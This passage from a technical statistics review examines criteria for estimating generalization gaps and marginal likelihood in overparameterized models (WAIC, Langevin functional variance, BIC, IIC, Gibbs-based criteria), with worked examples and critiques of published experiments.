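where e is the error before inclusion. If the inputs are isotropic and all have the same length, 1/(1 + χ(x)) is 1 − p/n below the threshold. The training error is then (1 − p/n)² times the error at new inputs, which is the relation that GCV uses.

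For a correct linear model, the gap becomes σ²(γ + γ/(1 − γ)), which matches the exact calculation for normal inputs. TIC keeps only the first-order term, 2σ²γ, so it misses the divergence at p = n. Beyond p = n, the predicted gap falls as γ grows, while 2σ²γ keeps rising.

Takahashi's predictions for linear regression were accurate in simulations with 100 inputs, both when the true function was linear and when it was a two-layer neural network. Another test used 515,345 songs, with 90 audio measurements as inputs and the release year as the response. With about 100,000 songs to estimate the averages in the equations, the predictions were again accurate if the calculation used full matrices. With diagonal matrices, they were inaccurate for small training sets because the audio measurements are correlated. About 2,000 songs were enough for almost exact predictions, but 500 were not.

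These tests cover regressions with at most 100 coefficients. Applying the same equations to a large network would require p × p matrices, which would create the same memory problem as TIC. Takahashi also expands the gap in powers of the loss, which gives WAIC as the first term, but finds no useful bound on the later terms.

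## Bayesian criteria for models that interpolate

TIC requires inverting a curvature matrix, but this matrix has no inverse for most networks with more parameters than observations. Bayesian criteria avoid the inversion by averaging over many parameter values instead of expanding around the best one. The analyst chooses a prior distribution over the parameters, and the posterior distribution is proportional to this prior times the likelihood of the data.

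WAIC, the widely applicable information criterion, estimates the loss on new data, so it corrects for the generalization gap. BIC and its successors instead approximate the marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a model and its prior assign to the training responses. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### WAIC and the functional variance

A Bayesian prediction averages the density p(y | x, θ) over the posterior. The training loss is minus the logarithm of this averaged density, averaged over the training observations. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic Equivalence of Bayes Cross Validation and Widely Applicable Information Criterion*, gives the criterion as

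WAIC = training loss + V/n, where V = Σ Var[log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)]

and the variance is over the posterior. V is called the functional variance. It measures how much the fit to each observation changes as θ moves through the values that the data leave plausible.

For example, when an analyst estimates the mean of 100 normal observations with known variance and a flat prior, V averages 0.995, close to AIC's parameter count of 1. For well-behaved models in large samples, V approaches the trace in TIC.

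V remains finite when the curvature matrix has no inverse. For example, a model might predict abx from an input x, with parameters a and b. Doubling a and halving b leaves the prediction unchanged, so the likelihood is flat in one direction. As data accumulate, the posterior for the product ab narrows, while the posterior for a alone stays wide. Only the product affects the likelihood, so if its true value is not zero, V is close to 1 in large samples, whereas AIC counts two parameters.

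The flat direction makes this model singular, like most neural networks and mixture models. Watanabe shows that the average of WAIC differs from the average loss on new data by less than order 1/n, for both regular and singular models. The result assumes that p stays fixed as n grows, that the parameter set is bounded, and that the likelihood is smooth. For models that are both singular and wrong, the result requires a further condition that sometimes fails.

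Watanabe also proves that WAIC and Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation become equivalent in every large sample, not just on average. The cross-validation error and the error on new data, each measured relative to the best possible parameters, add up to approximately 2λ/n, where λ depends on the model, the prior and the true distribution, and equals p/2 for regular models. When the error on new data is unusually high, the cross-validation error is therefore unusually low by about the same amount. Efron found the same negative relation in simulated logistic regressions.

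### WAIC when p grows with n

The link to cross-validation also shows where WAIC breaks down. The Bayesian leave-one-out loss on observation i is the logarithm of the posterior average of 1/p(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ). Expanding this logarithm gives the training loss, the variance in V, and then terms that depend on the fourth and higher cumulants of the log-likelihood. As n grows, these later terms become negligible if p is fixed, because the posterior narrows, but they remain in proportional asymptotics, where the log-likelihood of a single observation keeps varying by a similar amount under the posterior.

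Linear regression with a normal prior shows the size of the error. Let σ² = 1, let e be the training residual of an observation and h its leverage in the corresponding ridge regression. The posterior variance of its log-likelihood is then he² + h²/2. Suppose the inputs are isotropic and the prior is correct. With d = df/n, the leverages are all close to d and the average squared residual is 1 − d, so in large samples

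WAIC's correction = d − d²/2

actual gap at new inputs = d/(1 + d) − ½ log(1 − d²).

The two expressions agree up to terms of order d³, so WAIC is accurate when the degrees of freedom are a small fraction of n. The table gives values in log loss per observation for a signal variance of 5.

| γ = p/n | df/n | Actual gap | WAIC's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.094 | 0.093 |
| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
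| 2 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 1.01 | 0.48 |

WAIC's correction cannot exceed 0.5 here, but the actual gap grows without bound as d approaches 1. At γ = 10, the correction is less than half the actual gap, even though the prior and noise variance are correct.

### The functional variance with more parameters than observations

In *A generalization gap estimation for overparameterized models via the Langevin functional variance*, Okuno and Yano (2021) prove that the functional variance V can still estimate the generalization gap when p exceeds n. They study linear regression and define the gap for a single parameter vector drawn from the posterior, measured on new responses at the training inputs. Summed over the n observations, this gap equals the degrees of freedom of ridge regression. The difference between the expected V and this gap shrinks at a rate close to 1/√n, whatever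 p is.

The theorem rests on several conditions:

- The prior is normal with variance σ²/(αn) for each coefficient, where α is a ridge penalty that stays above zero as n grows.
- The likelihood uses the true noise variance σ², although the noise itself need not be normal. A wrong value would make the posterior too wide or too narrow.
- The inputs are normal, and their variances add up to a bounded total, however many inputs there are.
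- The largest coefficient shrinks at least as fast as 1/√p.

The bound on the total variance is the most restrictive condition. It keeps the degrees of freedom bounded as n grows, so df/n goes to zero even though p exceeds n. Isotropic inputs violate the bound because their total variance is p. The theorem therefore covers models with many parameters but few effective ones and excludes models that fit the noise in every response. When a model interpolates, each leverage is 1 and each residual is zero, so V is n/2 while the gap at the training inputs is n.

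Computing V directly requires samples from a posterior with a p × p covariance matrix. Okuno and Yano replace them with a Langevin sampler, which is gradient descent with added noise. It starts from the fitted parameters and repeats

new θ = old θ − step × gradient of the penalized loss + random normal noise.

If the steps are small and the noise is suitably scaled, the parameter values along the path approximate samples from the posterior. The analyst records each observation's log-likelihood at every step, computes its variance along the path, and sums these variances over all observations. The method needs no second derivatives, so it can also be used for neural networks. With 100 observations and 2,000 parameters, it took 5.3 seconds, compared with 18.9 seconds using exact posterior samples.

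In the linear experiments, p was 1.5 times n. When the singular values of the input matrix fell off quickly, the gap with 800 observations was 4.46 and the Langevin estimate was 4.34. TIC with a cut-off for small curvatures gave 278, because it roughly equals the number of directions left after the cut-off. When the singular values fell off more slowly, violating the variance condition, the gap was 30.0 with 200 observations and 43.5 with 800, and the Langevin estimates were 22.3 and 39.4.

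Okuno and Yano also simulated networks with one hidden layer and 350 to 2,550 parameters. The estimates were 73 to 106 percent of the gap with 1,000 observations, and 31 to 65 percent with 50. All of these gaps are for the training inputs, so they leave out the extra error at new inputs.

On seven real data sets with 208 to 949 observations, the training loss plus the Langevin correction had a rank correlation of 0.75 with ten-fold cross-validation. This is weak support, because each cross-validation run started from a network already trained on all the data, including the held-out observations, which can make the cross-validation error too low. Okuno and Yano also dropped some runs in which training was unstable.

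### BIC's approximation to the marginal likelihood

The marginal likelihood is

m = ∫ p(y | θ) π(θ) dθ,

where π is the prior density. The integral is rarely easy to compute. BIC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces the likelihood with a normal curve around its peak θ̂. If J is the curvature of the log-likelihood per observation, this gives

−2 log m ≈ −2ℓ(θ̂) + p log n − p log 2π + log det J − 2 log π(θ̂).

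With p fixed, only the first two terms grow with n, and BIC keeps just those. When p grows in proportion to n, the omitted terms grow too. With 100 observations, p log n is 4.6p and the omitted p log 2π is 1.8p, about 40 percent as large.

The Laplace approximation behind BIC fails once p exceeds n. In least squares, J is then singular, so log det J is minus infinity. The likelihood is constant along some directions in parameter space, so the integral is finite only because of the prior. BIC omits the prior, which is the only part of the formula that could distinguish between parameter values that fit equally well.

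### The Interpolating Information Criterion

Hodgkinson, van der Heide and colleagues (2023), in *The Interpolating Information Criterion for Overparameterized Models*, avoid the flat directions by changing what they integrate over. The likelihood depends on the p parameters only through the n fitted values z. The prior on θ implies a prior π* on these fitted values, and both descriptions give the same marginal likelihood:

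∫ p(y | θ) π(θ) dθ = ∫ p(y | z) π*(z) dz.

The integral on the right belongs to a dual model with n unknowns instead of p, whose likelihood has a single peak at z = y. As the noise variance in the likelihood goes to zero, the integral approaches π*(y). In this limit, the marginal likelihood is the prior density at the observed responses.

For most models, π*(y) still requires an integral over all exact fits. Hodgkinson and colleagues approximate it by concentrating the prior around its peak and applying Laplace's method along the set of exact fits. They then choose the prior's scale to maximize the result. For one response per observation, this leads to

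IIC = log log[π(θ₀)/π(θ*)] + (1/n) log det(DDᵀ) + (1/n) log K − log n.

Lower values are better. θ₀ is the peak of the prior, and θ* is the exact fit with the highest prior density. D contains the derivatives of the n fitted values with respect to the parameters, evaluated at θ*.

The first term is small when the model can fit the data without moving far from the prior's peak. The second measures sharpness, or how strongly small parameter changes affect the fitted values. DDᵀ is the neural tangent kernel matrix, so it is n × n even for a very large network. K compares the curvature of minus the log prior along the set of exact fits with its curvature at θ₀, and penalizes models whose exact fits quickly leave the region of high prior density. The last term adjusts for sample size.

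For linear regression with a normal prior, θ* is the minimum-norm solution, D is the input matrix X and K is 1. Apart from a constant,

IIC = log ‖θ*‖² + (1/n) log det(XXᵀ) − log n.

The earlier example has input vectors (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1) and responses 3 and 0. The minimum-norm coefficients are (2, 1, −1), with a squared length of 6, and det(XXᵀ) is 3. The criterion is log 6 + ½ log 3 − log 2 = 1.65.

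If the analyst adds a fourth input with values 1 and −1, the coefficients become (1, 1, 0, 1), with a squared length of 3, and the determinant rises to 9. The criterion falls to 1.50, favoring the larger model, because the decrease in coefficient length outweighs the increase in sharpness. Multiplying all inputs by a constant would not change the criterion for either model, because the effects on length and sharpness cancel.

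In large samples with isotropic inputs, the criterion can be compared with the exact error. For a signal variance of 5 and a noise variance of 1, the criterion is 2.01 at γ = 1.1, 1.64 at γ = 2, 1.68 at γ = 3 and 1.76 at γ = 10. It ranks these four cases in the same order as the error at new inputs. The criterion is lowest near γ = 1.6, where the excess error is 3.54, close to its minimum of 3.47 at γ = 1.81. This comparison does not test selection on a single data set, because each γ is a different problem. Isotropic inputs also favour the criterion, since no direction is special and a normal prior with equal variances is reasonable.

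Hodgkinson and colleagues tested the criterion on random Fourier features of handwritten digits, with samples of 1,000 images. They plotted BIC below the threshold and their own criterion above it. Except near the threshold, the combined curve had the same double descent shape as the test error.

The theory developed by Hodgkinson and colleagues covers a wide class of smooth models, but neural networks raise further difficulties. The derivation requires a unique θ*, which a network with interchangeable hidden units usually lacks. The analyst also needs a prior for which the trained network is θ*, but the prior implied by a training algorithm is often unknown. The theory doesn't cover classification with the usual log loss, because no finite parameters reach zero loss, so they suggest using a squared-error score instead.

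### Regularization against sharpness

*A Regularization-Sharpness Tradeoff for Linear Interpolators*, from February 2026, extends the criterion to exact fits that minimize Σ|θⱼ|^q for other values of q. It calls the term with the coefficient norm "regularization" and the rest of the criterion "sharpness". For q = 2, adding features usually lowers the regularization term and raises the sharpness term, as in the example with two observations. For q = 1, which sets many coefficients to zero, both terms fell as the models grew.

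The paper tested the criterion on eight data sets, seven of images and one of facial temperature measurements. It varied the number of random Fourier features above the threshold and compared the criterion with the test error. For q = 2, the rank correlation was 1.000 on six data sets, 0.984 on another and 0.799 on the temperature data.

These correlations are less impressive than they look because only the number of features varied. The regularization term alone had a rank correlation of −1.000 with that number. If test error falls steadily as features are added, any quantity that also falls steadily, such as the negative of the number of features, will rank the models perfectly.

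The results for q = 3 point to the same weakness. The proof of the formula for q > 2 replaces det(QᵀΛQ) with det Λ, where Λ is diagonal and Q has more rows than columns. With two coefficients and one observation, Q can be (1, 1)ᵀ/√2. If the diagonal entries of Λ are a and b, the first determinant is (a + b)/2 and the second is ab. The formula therefore does not follow, yet the reported correlations for q = 3 were again 1.000 on six data sets. The replacement is valid for q = 2 because Λ is then the identity.

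A more demanding test used polynomial features on the temperature data, where larger models did not keep improving. The criterion did not keep falling either, and it roughly followed the test error. This is better evidence that the criterion measures more than model size, but it comes from one data set.

The paper also connects the marginal likelihood to test error through a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the expected loss using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the posterior from the prior. It applies the bound to a posterior that contains only exact fits. A continuous prior normally gives the set of exact fits probability zero, so the divergence is infinite and the bound gives no finite limit on the loss. The criterion's success at ranking models therefore has to be shown by experiment or direct calculation.

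### Gibbs-based criteria at a fixed p/n

Chen, Bu and Wornell (2023), in *Gibbs-Based Information Criteria and the Over-Parameterized Regime*, treat both aims within one framework. They study the Gibbs algorithm, which draws parameters with probability proportional to

π(θ) exp(−β × training loss).

With log loss and β = n, this is the Bayesian posterior. An identity from earlier work gives the exact expected gap as I/β for any p and n, where I measures the dependence between the training data and the drawn parameters. I is the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between their joint distribution and the product of their marginal distributions.

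Adding I/β to the training loss gives the Gibbs-based AIC. When p is fixed and n is large, this penalty becomes p/n, which matches AIC's penalty on this scale. In a test with 600 observations, both versions selected 110 random features, the number that gave the lowest test error.

However, the identity does not readily give a correction for larger models, because I depends on how the fitted parameters vary across training samples, which cannot be observed in a single sample. Chen and colleagues note that in practice the gap can be estimated with validation data, and they focus on the marginal likelihood for p > n.

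For the marginal likelihood, they use another exact identity:

−(1/n) log m = average training loss under the posterior + (1/n) KL(posterior ‖ prior).

The identity follows from taking the logarithm of the posterior density and averaging. This requires no Laplace approximation, so the identity holds on both sides of the threshold. The Gibbs-based BIC estimates the first term from a parameter vector drawn by a sampler. In the classical limit, its penalty becomes p log n/(2n), the same as BIC's.

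In a random-feature model, a fixed random layer transforms the inputs and the analyst fits only the output weights w. The posterior is normal, and the KL term has two parts. One is (λ/2σ²)‖ŵ‖², where λ is the ridge penalty implied by the prior. The other depends on the eigenvalues of the feature matrix. Chen and colleagues derive its limit when the numbers of observations, inputs and features grow in proportion. The simple formula requires special activation functions, but it was also close in simulations with ReLU and sigmoid units.

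The main experiment fitted models with ReLU features to 200 observations from a linear model with 400 inputs. Test error peaked at 200 features, then fell below its earlier minimum as more features were added. Classical BIC and WBIC, Watanabe's version of BIC for singular models, both rely on large n, and each chose a model of moderate size. The Gibbs-based BIC chose a large model, and test error was also lowest for a large model.

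But the Gibbs-based BIC had no peak at the threshold, and changing the prior affected it differently from the test error. The formula explains both findings. The squared coefficient length ‖ŵ‖² peaks at the threshold, but it is multiplied by λ in the criterion, so with λ = 0.001 even a large peak adds little to the penalty. Reducing λ further made the fitted coefficients longer but this part of the penalty smaller. The KL term could also be much smaller than the actual generalization gap, so it does not estimate the gap.

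The likelihood in this experiment assumed a noise variance of 0.0025, but the true value was 0.1. The marginal likelihood was therefore computed with the wrong noise variance, and the experiment does not show how large the mismatch would be with the correct one.

### When the two aims lead to different models

In the example with two observations, changing the prior variance can reverse the choice of model without changing any prediction. With no noise and a prior variance of τ for each coefficient, every τ gives the minimum-norm fit, but the marginal likelihood of the model with three inputs is 37 times as high at τ = 3 as at τ = 300. If both models use τ = 300, the marginal likelihood favours three inputs over four by a factor of 1.7. If each model uses its own best τ, as in IIC, the marginal likelihood favours four inputs by a factor of 1.15. The average squared leave-one-out error does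 not depend on τ and is lower with four inputs (4.5) than with three (5.625).

The difference comes from what the marginal likelihood scores. By the rules of probability,

log m = Σ log p(yᵢ | y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁),

so it adds up how well the model predicts each response from the ones before it, starting with no data at all. With 200 observations, half of the terms come from predictions based on fewer than 100. A vague prior makes the early predictions poor and lowers the total, even if the model trained on all 200 observations predicts very well. The expected loss on new data concerns only that final model.

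An analyst who wants to predict can still use the marginal likelihood to choose between interpolating models, since Cp and AIC leave them tied. This works best when the prior's scale is fitted separately for each model and the prior's shape suits the problem. But for linear and kernel regression, the leave-one-out shortcut is usually a better choice. It uses the same matrix XXᵀ as IIC, estimates the squared error directly and needs no prior. IIC would be more useful for trained neural networks, where no such shortcut has been established, but experiments so far cover only linear models on fixed features.

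Maximizing the marginal likelihood is a sensible way to choose a ridge penalty if the coefficients really are draws from the assumed normal prior, because the penalty that matches the prior also minimizes the expected error. In other cases, Patil and colleagues found that the best penalty can be negative. A negative penalty would require a normal prior with negative variance, which is impossible, so maximizing the marginal likelihood cannot select it, but generalized cross-validation (GCV) can.

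The marginal likelihood is the right quantity when the prior is part of the hypothesis. For example, two scientific theories may use the same regression equation but predict effects of different sizes. After enough data, their fitted models would predict almost equally well, so an estimate of test error could not separate the theories. The marginal likelihood could still separate them because it also includes how well each theory predicted the data before any fitting.
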